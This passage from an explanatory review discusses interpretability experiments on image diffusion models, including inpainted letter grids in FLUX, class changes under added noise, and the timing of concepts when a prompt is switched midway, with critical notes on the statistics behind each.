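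Masking can also fail to hide the letter completely because of the image autoencoder. Most systems mask the compressed picture, as if each position in it depended only on the pixels directly beneath it. *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (Bradbury and Zhong, 2025) calculates that each position in FLUX's compressed picture depends on a region 217 pixels wide, even before counting attention layers, which can carry information further. If a program compresses the whole page before hiding the letter, traces of the letter may survive in the positions that remain visible. A letter test should therefore blank out the letter's pixels before the autoencoder processes the page.

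The other approach is to train a model to take a mask as input. *GLIDE* (2021), which introduced an early text-to-image model from OpenAI, explains that with resetting, the denoiser gets only a noisy version of the surroundings until the end. The developers therefore erased random regions of training pictures and gave the denoiser the remaining noise-free pixels along with the mask. Stable Diffusion's inpainting version works similarly. According to its page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, the denoiser has five extra input channels, four for the compressed masked picture and one for the mask. Its developers trained it this way for 440,000 steps, and the mask covered the whole picture in a quarter of the examples.

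FLUX.1 Fill, the model in the letter experiment below, is also of this kind. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX.1 Tools* describes it as a model that edits or extends a picture from a text description and a mask. *TGIF2* (2026), a dataset of inpainted forgeries, explains that Fill has the same architecture as the ordinary FLUX.1 [dev] but was trained further for inpainting. This training changed the weights, so results for Fill may not hold for FLUX.1 [dev], which draws pictures from text.

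### Likely completions and correct ones

Raj and Esha (2026), in *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors*, describe the aim of inpainting as drawing a sample from

p(hidden part | visible part)

where the probabilities come from what the model learned in training. A completion is thus one draw from what the model treats as likely in that context. If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 in "C_T", about four completions in ten will contain something else, perhaps a U or an O, and those would also make English words. One wrong letter doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, and one right letter may be luck.

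This only holds if the inpainting method samples properly, which Raj and Esha found a way to test. They work on particle detectors, where physicists want to reconstruct the readings of dead sensors. They generated 1,000 detector images with a diffusion model, hid a square in each, and had each of several inpainting methods use the same model to produce 50 completions of every square. Because the hidden content also came from the model, it should be indistinguishable from a perfect method's completions. If the original and the 50 completions are ranked by total energy, for example, the original should be equally likely to take any of the 51 places. Any systematic departure must come from the method, since the same model produced both. Researchers could run a similar check on letters before blaming a failure on what the model has learned.

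The size of the mask also matters. In one of Lugmayr and colleagues' tests of their method, RePaint, the mask left only the central sixteenth of a face picture visible. A competing method, LaMa, came closer to the hidden original, with a perceptual distance of 0.342 against RePaint's 0.435, but people judged RePaint's picture more realistic about 75% of the time. When so little of the picture is left, many different completions are reasonable, and a score for matching the original penalises most of them. If a small mask leaves the foot of a letter sticking out, the model may only need to continue a line. *Exploring the GLIDE model for Human Action-effect Prediction* (2022) reports a similar trade-off for photographs of actions, where a large mask removes the scene and a small one may not cover everything the action changes.

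Even a well-sized mask can reveal the missing letter through its shape. A narrow gap suggests an I and a wide one an M, which is a good reason to print letters in cells of equal size. The model can also copy the missing letter if it appears elsewhere on the page in the same form.

### Prompting with pictures

In *Visual Prompting via Image Inpainting*, Bar, Gandelsman and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of puzzle into a general method. They arranged pictures in a two-by-two grid. The top row had an example, such as a photograph and a mask marking the object in it. The bottom row had a new photograph and a blank, which the model had to fill with the matching mask. Their model filled the blank by choosing pieces from a fixed vocabulary of image patches, not by diffusion.

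They also included a baseline that copied the example's answer into the blank, ignoring the new photograph. Copying scored between 13 and 18 on four sets of photographs, where 100 is perfect overlap, because objects often sit near the middle. Their best model scored between 24 and 30. VQGAN, another network trained on the same data, did about as well as copying, scoring between 13 and 18. Without the baseline, those scores would have looked like partial success.

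The training data made a large difference. The best model was trained on 88,645 figures from computer vision papers, many of which show photographs beside their masks. The same kind of network trained only on ImageNet scored between 2 and 7. So some of the best model's success came from training on similar layouts, and a model can fail a grid puzzle because its training data contained few grids.

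Bar and colleagues also tried letters in different fonts. The model could apply a given style to new content, but it struggled to predict the next letter. It also had trouble with longer sequences, even when both style and content were available. They gave a few illustrative examples and no success rate.

### The letter grids

In *Does FLUX Know What It's Writing?*, Chang, Feucht and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to ask whether FLUX represents letters independently of their printed form. They cite Douglas Hofstadter's suggestion that "What is the letter 'a'?" may be the central problem of AI. FLUX is a good subject because it writes legibly. When it has no text to copy, though, it tends to mix English words with nonsense made of well-formed letters.

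Chang and colleagues printed letters on an evenly spaced grid, blanked out one cell and had FLUX.1 Fill complete it. They left the prompt empty and set guidance to zero, so nobody was telling the model in words which letter to write. There were four settings:

- Capitalization, repeated word: the same word fills the grid, with one line in a different case.
- Capitalization, word pairs: each word appears twice, once in each case.
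- Font, repeated word: the same word fills the grid, with one line in a different font.
- Font, word pairs: each word appears twice, in two different fonts.

They ran each setting with real words and with random strings, drawing 30 completions for each of 50 images. A text-recognition program identified the letters, and a classifier that they had trained on four fonts identified the font. These were the results, in per cent:

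| Setting | Correct character, words | Correct character, random strings | Correct case or font, words | Correct case or font, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization, repeated word | 39.6 | 23.9 | 56.9 | 51.7 |
| Capitalization, word pairs | 16.4 | 2.0 | 67.6 | 64.4 |
| Font, repeated word | 12.1 | 17.2 | 19.8 | 26.4 |
| Font, word pairs | 6.5 | 3.5 | 29.2 | 30.0 |
| Chance | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50 for case, 25 for font | 50 for case, 25 for font |

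The 39.6% for repeated words is the most impressive result, because in the capitalization settings a character counts as correct only if its case is also right. Copying the lower-case "a" from another line would count as wrong, so for most letters the model had to produce a different form from the one in the same position on the other lines. But copying could still work for c, o, s, v, w, x and z, whose capitals are nearly enlarged copies of the lower-case letters, and for words such as "LETTER", which has a second capital E and T on the same line. It would be easy to score those cases separately to see how much they contribute.

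The 23.9% for random strings is lower, but it is better evidence in one respect. FLUX may have seen thousands of STOP signs and could complete "ST_P" from the look of the whole word, whereas it can't have learned a random string that way. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on matching the visual pattern when there are no recognisable words.

In word pairs, the missing letter's counterpart appears in only one other word, whereas in the repeated-word grid it appears on every other line. Accuracy fell to 16.4% for words and 2.0% for random strings. The random-string completions had the right case 64.4% of the time, so the model seemed to respond to the change of case. But picking one of the 26 letters at random and getting the case right 64.4% of the time would give the correct answer 2.5% of the time, so there is no sign that the model carried the letter's identity from one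 case to the other in random strings.

Chance is also higher than 2.0% for some of these scores. Two letters picked at random from ordinary English text match about 6.5% of the time, because E and T are so common. A model could therefore reach the 6.5% score for words in the font-pairs setting by writing common English letters in the right case, regardless of which one was missing. For random strings, guessing a letter in the right case gives 3.8%, slightly more than the model's 3.5%. The scores for repeated words and the 16.4% for capitalization pairs are above these levels.

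The font settings gave the strangest results in the table. A character counts as correct in any font, so the model could have scored well by copying the letter from another line, but with repeated words it was right only 12.1% of the time. The font was right in 19.8% of cases, which is below chance, perhaps because the other lines led the model to use the wrong font. Since copying would have been enough to score well, a low score in this setting doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks a concept of letters.

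### How noisy the scores are

About 30% of the completed cells were unrecognisable, even though Chang and colleagues had chosen the grid size at which the model copied letters most accurately. With larger or smaller cells, it tended to draw things other than letters. Chang and colleagues don't say how they scored the unrecognisable cells. If all of them counted as errors, the 39.6% that were correct would be about 57% of the legible cells. If the recognition program assigned letters to some of them, a few would have been marked correct by chance.

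The recognition program is 86.79% accurate on printed English. It processed each cell separately, so it had little basis for telling a capital O from a small one. The font classifier scored 100% on letters that were not in its training data, but those were clean prints, and Chang and colleagues warn that it may not work as well on FLUX's output. They recommend looking at the 120 randomly selected completions in the paper for a better impression.

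The 1,500 completions in each setting also come from only 50 images. If the model always succeeded on some images and always failed on the others, the standard error of the 39.6% success rate would be about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 1,500 independent trials. The gap of 15.7 points between words and random strings would then be less than twice the standard error of the gap. The true standard errors are probably between these two extremes, and could be estimated from the success rate for each image.

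### Memorised fonts and general letters

Chang and colleagues did not think correct completions could show that a model has a general concept of letters. The model might have memorised common fonts, including which capital goes with which small letter in each. It could then fill in "C_T" in a familiar font without representing the letter A across fonts.

To distinguish between the two explanations, they trained linear probes to identify letters from the model's activations and tested them on fonts left out of the training. If the model stored each font separately, probes trained on some fonts should fail on the others. They trained the same probes on the autoencoder's compressed image to measure how much letter information was present before the denoiser ran. They also trained probes to identify the font, which they tested on unseen letters, and probes to identify the case, which they tested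 on unseen fonts.

The font and case probes already did well on the compressed picture, and in the denoiser their accuracy reached 95%. But the letter probes generalised to unseen fonts only in the denoiser's middle layers, and failed on the compressed picture and in the early and late layers. Unlike the completions alone, this is decent evidence that the denoiser computes something about letter identity that the autoencoder does not supply in a simple form.

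But a font that is new to the probe may have been in FLUX's training data. Greenberg (2025) notes in *Demystifying Flux Architecture* that the developers have not released official documentation of the training setup, so nobody outside the company can check which fonts the data included. The probes suggest that the model represents the same letter similarly in several fonts, but they do not establish that it would do so in a font it was not trained on.

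Chang and colleagues also sorted the activations into 25 clusters without telling the program which letters were which. On the compressed picture, the clusters mostly followed font and case. At layer 31, in the middle of the denoiser, they were largely uninterpretable. So the activations don't group neatly by letter without labels. This doesn't contradict the probes, because a clustering program follows the largest differences in the data, and letter identity may account for only a small part of them.

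The probes used only the visible letters, at the first denoising step, and left out the blank cell. They therefore found information about letters already on the page, which the model may or may not use to choose the missing letter.

### Tests that would tighten the inference

A newly designed font would make memorisation much less plausible. Researchers could commission an alphabet with unusual strokes, keep it off the internet, and print the capitalization grids in it, using random strings in which no letter repeats. The model would have to draw a capital G it had never seen, guided by a small g and the style of the other capitals. As a control, they could design 26 pairs of meaningless symbols with the same strokes and print them in the same layout. The model would have no way to know a missing symbol's partner, so any success would come from a leak or a quirk of the scoring. If the model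 did well on the letters but failed on the symbols, copying or memorised fonts could not easily explain the difference.

To find out whether the middle-layer representation contributes to the writing, researchers would have to change it. Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) did something similar with Bar and colleagues' model in *Finding Visual Task Vectors*. They averaged the outputs of the model's attention heads over many examples of a task, such as adding colour to a grey photograph. They then inserted some of these averages, at places chosen by a search procedure, while the model processed a new photograph with no example beside it. The model did the task better than it had with the usual example, so the inserted activations must have carried information about the task that the model could use.

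The equivalent experiment for letters would start from a grid where FLUX reliably fills the blank with an R. Researchers would average the middle-layer activations for R and for K over many fonts, subtract the R average from the K average, and add the result to the activations at the visible Rs, keeping the seed fixed. The page would still show only Rs. If the blank now came out as a K in the right font, and random changes of the same size did not have this effect, the model would be using the representation to fill the blank. If the blank stayed an R, the probes might have found something the model computes but does not use for this task, or the change might have been too small or in the wrong layers.

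## Noise strength: how much noise turns a leopard into another animal

Unlike a mask, which hides one part of a picture completely, noise hides every part to some extent. In the experiments below, researchers add a chosen amount of noise to an existing picture and have the model remove it. With a little noise, the same leopard comes back with slightly different eyes, but with more, the result may be a wolf or a butterfly. A perfect denoiser, computed from a formula with no trained network, also switches from one class to another as the noise increases. The noise level at which the leopard disappears may therefore depend more on the pictures than on the model, so it may not be a good measure of how well the model represents leopards.

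### From a picture to noise and back

The program can add all the noise in one step with the mixing formula used in training, which weights the picture by √a and the noise by √(1 − a). The denoiser then runs from that noise level to the end, as if its own earlier steps had produced the noisy picture. Fresh noise gives a different result each time, so the researcher can repeat the process many times on one photograph and count how often the result is still a leopard.

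Many image-to-image tools offer the same procedure through a setting called "strength". With 50 steps and a strength of 0.6, the program adds as much noise as an image would have with 30 steps left, then runs those 30 steps. With a strength of 1, it runs all 50, and almost nothing of the original picture remains.

The setting counts steps, and the amount of noise at a given step depends on the model's schedule. In Stable Diffusion, a strength of 0.6 gives the picture a weight of about 0.40 and the noise 0.92. On the linear schedule that many earlier models use, the weights are 0.16 and 0.99. A threshold found on one model therefore doesn't carry over to another. These tools also use a prompt and guidance, and the prompt "a leopard" would pull the result back towards a leopard at any strength. To study when the class of a picture changes, it's better to use a model that takes no prompt or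 label. (Researchers also add noise to test whether an edited model has forgotten a concept, which raises other problems.)

### What became of the leopard

Sclocchi and colleagues used a model of this kind with 1,000 noise levels, trained on ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. At low noise, only details such as the leopard's eyes changed. Past a certain level, the leopard became a wolf with eyes, nose and ears like the leopard's. At a still higher level, it became a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. In other examples, a dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the car's headlights.

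To measure this over 10,000 pictures, ten from each class, they ran each original and its new version through ConvNeXt, the image classifier described earlier, and compared the activations at every layer using cosine similarity. Early layers respond mostly to local features like edges and textures, while the final outputs give a score for each class. The similarity of the final outputs fell sharply near step 500. The similarity of the early layers declined smoothly from the start, and after the drop it was higher than that of any other layer. Three versions of another classifier, ResNet, gave the same pattern.

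Halfway through the steps is already very noisy. On the linear schedule, the picture has a weight of 0.28 there and the noise 0.96.

The drop may look sharper than it is, because the curves show the most common similarity among the 10,000 pictures rather than the average. If the share of pictures that have changed class rose slowly from 40% to 60%, the most common value would jump from "same class" to "different class" even though nothing sudden had happened. However, *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024) plots averages and still finds a sharp drop, about 60% of the way through the steps. So the drop is probably real, though its exact position depends on how one measures it.

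### Large-scale features and low-level features

Ho, Jain and Abbeel first did this experiment in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). They concluded from pictures of faces that a little noise changes only fine details, while a lot of noise preserves only large-scale features. Sclocchi and colleagues agree about small amounts of noise but disagree about large amounts, because the leopard in their pictures disappeared while its ears remained.

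The earlier experiment could hardly have shown this, because a model trained only on faces produces a face at every noise level, so the class can't change.

But the disagreement is partly about words. A patch of orange across the middle of a picture is large, and it is also low-level in the sense that an early layer of a classifier responds to it. Noise swamps fine detail first, because it is a weaker signal in photographs than broad areas of light and colour. The butterfly's inherited colours therefore fit both accounts. Ears and paws are harder for the older view to explain, since they are small. Still, a dark smudge might survive the noise where an ear was, and the denoiser might then draw a new ear there. Similar early-layer responses can't show whether an ear was preserved or redrawn with about the same shape and colour. In their later paper, Sclocchi and colleagues call the two descriptions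 complementary, since one concerns spatial scale and the other concerns parts and wholes.

### A tree of features

To explain the pattern, Sclocchi and colleagues use artificial data from the Random Hierarchy Model. Each example starts as a class label. A rule replaces the label with a short string of symbols, another rule replaces each of those with a string of smaller symbols, and so on down to the visible symbols, which represent pixels. A leopard, for example, would consist of a head and a body, and its head of ears and a muzzle. When the researchers set up the model, they randomly choose several alternative strings for each symbol, and no two symbols share a string.

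With data like this, one can calculate exactly what a perfect denoiser would do. The following tree is simpler than theirs, but small enough to work by hand:

- A leopard has a cat's head and a cat's body, and a wolf has a dog's head and a dog's body. No other combination exists.
- A short muzzle makes the head a cat's and a long one makes it a dog's, with either round or pointed ears.
- A spotted coat makes the body a cat's and a plain one makes it a dog's, with either a long or a short tail.

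The original is a leopard with round ears, a short muzzle, spots and a long tail. Suppose that after noise is added, each feature considered alone is still recognisable with probability 0.7. The calculation first goes up the tree. The muzzle gives a cat's head a probability of 0.7, and the spots give a cat's body the same probability. The combined weight is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for a leopard and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for a wolf. Since mixed animals don't exist, the probability of a leopard is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

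The calculation then goes back down from the class to the features. The probability of a short muzzle is now 0.84 too, because the spots on the body count as evidence about the head. The probability of round ears stays at 0.7, because ear shape doesn't depend on the species. One draws a new picture by picking the class first and then the features that go with it. In 16% of cases the result is a wolf with a long muzzle and a plain coat, and 70% of those wolves have the leopard's round ears.

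This method is called belief propagation. On a tree, it gives exact probabilities. Sampling from these probabilities is equivalent to running a perfect denoiser for an unlimited number of steps.

In a deep tree, the change of class becomes sudden. Sclocchi and colleagues ran trees with 32 symbols at each level, eight alternative strings for each symbol, two symbols in each string and ten levels. Only a quarter of all possible pairs of symbols are then valid, so a symbol's neighbours can often correct an error. If p is the average probability of the right symbol at one level, based on the evidence below it, their formula for the next level up is approximately:

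p' = (p² + 0.007 · (1 − p²)) / (p² + 0.25 · (1 − p²))

With p above about 0.29, each level is more certain than the one below, and with p under 0.29 it is less certain. Running the formulas up and down all ten levels from two nearby starting points gives:

| Probability of each visible symbol, considered alone | Original class returns | Each visible symbol returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 97% | 92% |
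| 0.25 | 3% | 54% |

A random guess would get the class right 3% of the time. So a modest increase in noise erases the class, while more than half of the visible symbols still reappear as parts of something else. These results show both features of the ImageNet curves that needed explaining, the sudden drop and the crossing.

The threshold exists only if the data have enough redundancy. For strings of two symbols, this means that fewer than about half of the possible pairs are valid. Otherwise errors spread up the tree, and if the tree is very deep, even slight noise makes the class unrecoverable.

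### Parts that change together

The tree also implies which changes should occur together. If the calculation gives a different head, the ears and muzzle below it may change with it. Near the threshold, symbols high in the tree start to change, so the blocks of visible symbols that change together should be largest there.

To test this prediction on ImageNet, Sclocchi and colleagues divided each picture into 49 patches and used CLIP to convert each patch into a vector. They noised and denoised 344 pictures 128 times each and measured how strongly the changes in different patches were correlated. The correlation was strongest at 0.6 to 0.7 of the way through the steps, close to where the class changed. They did a similar experiment with a language model that hides words and fills them in. The groups of words that changed together were longest, at seven or eight tokens, when about 60% of the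 text was hidden.

They also worked out what happens in artificial images in which neighbouring points are correlated but there is no hierarchy. The correlated regions kept growing until the last noise level, with no earlier peak. This control rules out ordinary smoothness as the explanation.

The peak doesn't rule out a long list of unrelated classes. Suppose there are a thousand classes with no tree connecting them, and every patch changes when the class does. At low noise the class almost never changes and at high noise it almost always does, so there is little variation for the patches to share. Around the threshold the class changes in about half of the runs, so the patches all change in some runs and all stay the same in others, which also produces a peak. The gradual growth of the blocks before the peak is better evidence for a hierarchy, although CLIP may contribute to that growth.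 By CLIP's last layer, each patch's vector contains information from the whole picture, so a change in one corner can alter the vectors everywhere.

### The same switch with no trained network

None of the calculations on trees involved a trained network. The class disappeared suddenly because of the rules that generated the data.

An even simpler case makes the same point. Suppose there are only two pictures in the world, +m and −m, which are equally common. Someone takes +m and adds noise. A perfect denoiser has to weigh the odds that the noisy picture x came from +m against the odds that it came from −m. The logarithm of these odds is:

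log-odds = 2√a · (m · x) / (1 − a)

Substituting x = √a · m + √(1 − a) · noise gives a mean of

2a|m|² / (1 − a)

and a variance of twice the mean. (This is a special case of a result by Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, for classes that are round clouds of points.) Here |m|² is the squared length of m, which measures how far apart the two pictures are. With |m|² = 100, the original returns this often:

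| a | Mean log-odds of the original | Chance that the original returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 22 | 99.9% |
| 0.03 | 6.2 | 94% |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 78% |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 55% |

At a = 0.5, when picture and noise have equal weights, there is no doubt which picture was the original. At a = 0.01, the original is lost in more than a fifth of the runs, and at smaller values the two pictures become almost equally likely results. If the pictures were twice as far apart, |m|² would be 400, and the same decline would happen at about a quarter of these values of a.

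The best possible denoiser for this world is a one-line formula. It estimates the clean picture as m · tanh(√a · (m · x)/(1 − a)), which compares x with one stored template. It reliably preserves the class only below a certain noise level, even though nobody would say it has a concept of anything.

A sudden change of class is therefore poor evidence that a model represents classes in any particular way. A denoiser that had memorised its training pictures would show one too, if pictures of the same class resembled one another. Sclocchi and colleagues use the trained model mainly to draw conclusions about the data, as their title suggests. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, likewise presents the transition as support for the view that natural data are built up from parts.

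The ImageNet result still shows that, before the drop, the model could restore a leopard from a picture that was mostly noise. To do that, it must have combined weak evidence from many parts of the picture. If the photographs were not in the training data, it can't have done so by recalling them. But the result only describes the model's output, so it doesn't show how the network combines the evidence.

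The two-picture world doesn't reproduce everything in the ImageNet experiment. Sclocchi and colleagues tried a version of it with two clouds of points in 1,024 dimensions, an exact denoiser and a small classifier. The class was lost about 60% of the way through the steps, but the similarity of the classifier's inner layers fell along with it, and the curves never crossed. The points in the two clouds differed only in their class and in random scatter, so they had no smaller features, such as an ear, that could survive when the class was lost.

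They conclude that the crossing requires data built from parts in a hierarchy, which may be too strong. Suppose the pictures also differ in background colour, independently of the class, and the colours are further apart than the classes, with a |m|² of 1,000. At a = 0.003, the original class returns 62% of the time, not much better than chance, while the original colour returns 94% of the time. This happens without a hierarchy, because the colour is easier to detect than the class. A hierarchy also explains other results, including the growing blocks of changes, but a wolf with a leopard's colouring isn't enough to show that the data has one.

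### Later measurements on other models

Handke and colleagues also studied the timing of class changes in a newer ImageNet model and in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They followed pictures as the model generated them, rather than adding noise to photographs, and estimated how uncertain the class still was at each step by comparing the model's predictions with and without a class label. In the ImageNet model, most classes became settled within a similar range of noise levels, but "tiger shark" was settled at high noise and over a wide range, and "paintbrush" only at much lower noise. They suggest that some classes depend on the coarse look of the whole picture, which is plausible for a shark in blue water, and others on fine structure.

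Handke and colleagues compared the prompt "a wooden chair" in Stable Diffusion with versions that added something. Blue walls and black-and-white colouring were settled early, while a window or a cat was settled later. They warn that adding a few words to a prompt can change more of the picture than intended. All these estimates also come from the model's own predictions, so systematic errors will distort the timing. Changing the prompt partway through a run is a more direct way to test when features are settled.

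*Interpreting the Synchronization Gap* (2026) applies a related method to diffusion transformers. Two runs start from a shared state and stay linked until a chosen step, then continue separately. A ResNet-50 then scores how similar the two finished pictures are, and the method estimates separate times for coarse and fine features.

These papers don't all time the same event. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) distinguishes the moment when one run becomes committed to a class from the moment when the noisy pictures as a whole first separate into groups, and the two can happen at different times.

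### Comparing a model with the ideal curve

If a perfect denoiser also switches classes, the informative cases are those where a trained model differs from it. A model might turn leopards into other animals at noise levels where the noisy pictures are still clearly identifiable as leopards. It would then be failing to use the available evidence, and if this happened only with leopards, the weakness would be specific to that class. A model might also switch at the right noise level but produce too many wolves.

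*When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) made this comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. If you pause a perfect model at some noise level and restart it many times with fresh noise, the share of restarts that end as a horse equals the probability, under the training data, that the noisy picture came from a horse. A classifier trained on noisy pictures can estimate that probability, which gives a standard for judging an actual model.

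Khilar paused 320 runs of a model called EDM at 12 noise levels and restarted each run 12 times from each level, for a total of 46,080 restarts. A separate classifier, 98.4% accurate on ordinary pictures, labelled the results. Whether the picture would show a vehicle or an animal was typically settled by a = 0.15, and the exact class by a = 0.45. On average, the share of restarts that landed in each class agreed well with the probabilities from the data. The agreement was slightly worse around the noise levels at which classes were being settled, but Khilar couldn't tell whether the model or the classifier caused this.

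The larger error was in how often each class appeared. EDM drew too many horses and cars and too few birds and deer, which changed the noise levels at which pairs of classes separated. When Khilar reweighted the real pictures to have the same mix of classes, they matched the model about as closely as one half of the real pictures matched the other. The model still separated classes at slightly higher noise levels, by about 11%. The sampler caused part of the imbalance, since a coarse version with 256 steps roughly doubled it. Someone who noticed only that noised birds tended to come back as horses might wrongly conclude that the network represented birds poorly.

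In DDPM, an older model, classes separated at 0.80 times the noise level at which they separated in the data, even after the same correction (uncertainty range 0.66 to 0.93). Khilar says this looks like the effect of classes that are too broad and overlap too much. If that is right, noised pictures should change class in DDPM at noise levels where an ideal denoiser would still return the original.

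This is much better evidence about a particular model than a sharp drop alone, partly because Khilar checked that the comparison could detect errors. Making the real pictures within each class slightly more typical, without changing the number in each class, shifted the timing by a factor of 1.18. But the comparison can detect only errors that affect which class a picture belongs to, so it might miss that a model draws every horse with five legs.

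It would be hard to repeat this for Stable Diffusion. Its training pictures have captions instead of a fixed set of classes, so one cannot simply look up how common leopards are. By design, guidance also pushes the pictures away from the training distribution. Handke and colleagues found that guidance over the whole run moved class decisions in their ImageNet model towards higher noise levels. One could still turn guidance off and use a narrow set of labelled pictures to test whether the model confuses leopards with jaguars at noise levels where a good classifier does not. If it did, the model would be missing a distinction that is present in the noisy picture, but finding where in the network that distinction is lost would require looking at the activations.

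## Changing the prompt midway: when a concept becomes fixed

The experiments with added noise start from a finished picture, but researchers can also change the prompt while the model is still making one. Suppose a run starts with "a realistic photo of a person" and someone adds the word "old" partway through. If the model has only laid out a rough head and shoulders, the finished portrait will probably show an old person. If only a few steps are left, the word comes too late to change the person's age. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Görgün, Sammani and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to measure how long different concepts stay open to change. This is narrower than measuring when the model forms each concept.

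### From "a person" to "an old person"

The program picks a seed and runs the denoiser with the plain prompt. At a chosen step, it switches to "a realistic photo of an old person" and runs the remaining steps from the unfinished image. It then repeats the run with the switch at each of the other steps. Runs from the same seed are identical up to the switch.

The earlier the prompt is switched, the less of the original picture remains. In a separate test with 88 pairs of prompts, Görgün and colleagues used CLIP to compare the pictures made with and without a switch. When they switched early enough for the new concept to appear in about 90% of runs, the average similarity was 0.77. When they switched later, at the point where it appeared in about 30% of runs, the average was 0.93. Switching early to a prompt with "old" in it therefore tends to produce a different photograph with an old person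 in it. A switch in the middle may age the person in the original photograph, and a late switch changes almost nothing.

A vision-language model, Qwen-VL, looks at each finished picture and answers a yes-or-no question about the concept. Concept insertion success is the share of runs in which the answer is yes:

insertion success at a step = runs that show the late concept / all runs switched at that step

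Here is an invented curve for "old", with 50 steps and 100 seeds. Time runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture).

| Steps done before the switch | Time | Runs that show an old person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 94 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 70 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 27 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 3 |

The 50% crossing is the latest switch that still works in at least half of the runs. Here it is 0.5, and the 70% crossing is 0.6. A larger number means that the word has to go in earlier. The crossings are 0.1 apart, or five steps, and a narrow gap means that a small delay lowers the success rate a lot.

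With 100 seeds, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which corresponds to two or three steps on this curve.

The height of the curve also affects where it crosses 50%. Suppose only 80 runs show an old person even when "old" is in the prompt from the start, and every other number shrinks in proportion. The crossing then moves from 0.5 to about 0.56, although the timing has not changed. A concept that the model draws badly, or that the judge often misses, will therefore seem to become fixed earlier. Dividing each curve by its starting value would correct for this.

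### Seeds, models and judges

Görgün and colleagues tested about 800 descriptions, placing each concept in eight contexts, such as a river in a landscape or in a street. The concepts included ages, animals, clothes, colours, weather and artistic styles. The five models were Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev.

A model sometimes draws a concept that the prompt doesn't mention. Stable Diffusion 2.1, for example, tends to put mountains in a "landscape", so adding "mountain" to the prompt would seem to work at any step. The researchers therefore dropped seeds for which the judge already found the concept in the image generated from the unchanged prompt. If that left too few seeds, they also used the concept as a negative prompt when generating that image.

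This makes the comparison cleaner, but it changes which pictures the curve describes. The remaining landscapes are those without mountains, perhaps beaches and plains, where a mountain may be harder to add. Where the researchers needed a negative prompt, they also pushed the picture away from the concept before trying to insert it. Crossings for common and rare concepts are therefore not quite comparable.

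Four different vision-language models gave closely matching curves for six animals, and rewording the prompts shifted the curves only slightly. This suggests that the results depend little on which model judges the images, although all four could share an error that a person would notice.

### Which concepts must go in early

Style, time of day, weather, season and colour had to go in earliest, and success fell off sharply afterwards. Gender and age could wait until about the middle. Accessories could usually wait longest among the human properties. These are their crossings in three of the models:

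| Model | 50% crossing | 70% crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| SDXL | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

In SDXL, adding an accessory to the prompt still worked half the time after 59% of the steps. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, adding a physical trait worked half the time after only 31% of the steps, so later additions usually failed.

The context also affected how late in generation a concept could be added. SDXL could add a baby to a playground later than to a bus stop, while the reverse was true of a teenager. It could add scrubs later in a hospital than in a street, but a suit later in a street than in a hospital. These reversals rule out the explanation that playgrounds or hospitals are just easier to edit. Görgün and colleagues conclude that unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, become fixed earlier than common ones.

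This could mean that the model represents which things belong together, but the images don't establish it. Many photographs of playgrounds contain small children, so a half-finished image of a playground may already contain a shape that resembles a baby. Unusual combinations may also fail more often from the start, which would move their crossings earlier for the reason given above.

Most pairs of concepts added at once to a Stable Diffusion 2.1 prompt behaved much as each concept did alone. "Female" and "sketch" were an exception, because both could be added later in generation together than separately.

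### Steps and noise levels

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev are rectified-flow models, trained on the straight-line mixture of image and noise described earlier. Concepts generally had to be added earlier in these two models than in the other three, and the gap between the crossings was narrower. Network type can't fully explain this, because PixArt-alpha is also a transformer but behaved more like the older U-Nets. But the models also differ in training data, text encoders and guidance settings, so two rectified-flow models are not enough to show that the training method is the cause.

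The comparison counts steps rather than noise, as the strength setting in image-to-image tools does. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) reports that in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, after 13 of 28 steps, when the time is about 0.54, the noise has a weight of 0.765 and the picture 0.235. This point is close to the 50% crossing for accessories in Stable Diffusion 3.5. The crossing in Stable Diffusion 2.1 came at 0.46, where its schedule gives the noise a weight of 0.82 and the picture 0.58.

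If Görgün and colleagues' runs followed the same schedule, accessories became hard to add when the ratio of noise to picture was about 3.3 to 1 in the newer model and 1.4 to 1 in the older one. This happened at a similar step in both models, but the noise levels differed much more.

### What a late failure means

The new prompt stays on from the switch until the end, so an early switch covers every step that a later one would. This is probably why success never rose as the switch moved later. For the same reason, high success for early switches doesn't show that the early steps caused it. To find out which steps matter, researchers could use "old" only between steps 10 and 20 and then return to the plain prompt. Ban and colleagues did something similar with negative prompts when they studied the delayed effect.

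How late a concept can be added also depends on how much of the picture has to change. Snow affects almost every part of a street scene, while a pair of glasses covers a small part of a face. It may be possible to add glasses later simply because there is less to redraw, not because the model forms its concept of glasses later than its concept of snow.

A late switch might also fail because the denoiser responds less to any prompt by then. Yamamoto and colleagues estimated how much different components of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium contributed to properties such as style and wetness, and found that the contribution through the prompt's tokens shrank at later steps. Raising the guidance strength after the switch would be a simple way to test this. If "old" then worked at later steps, the original crossing depended partly on how strongly the prompt influenced the denoiser.

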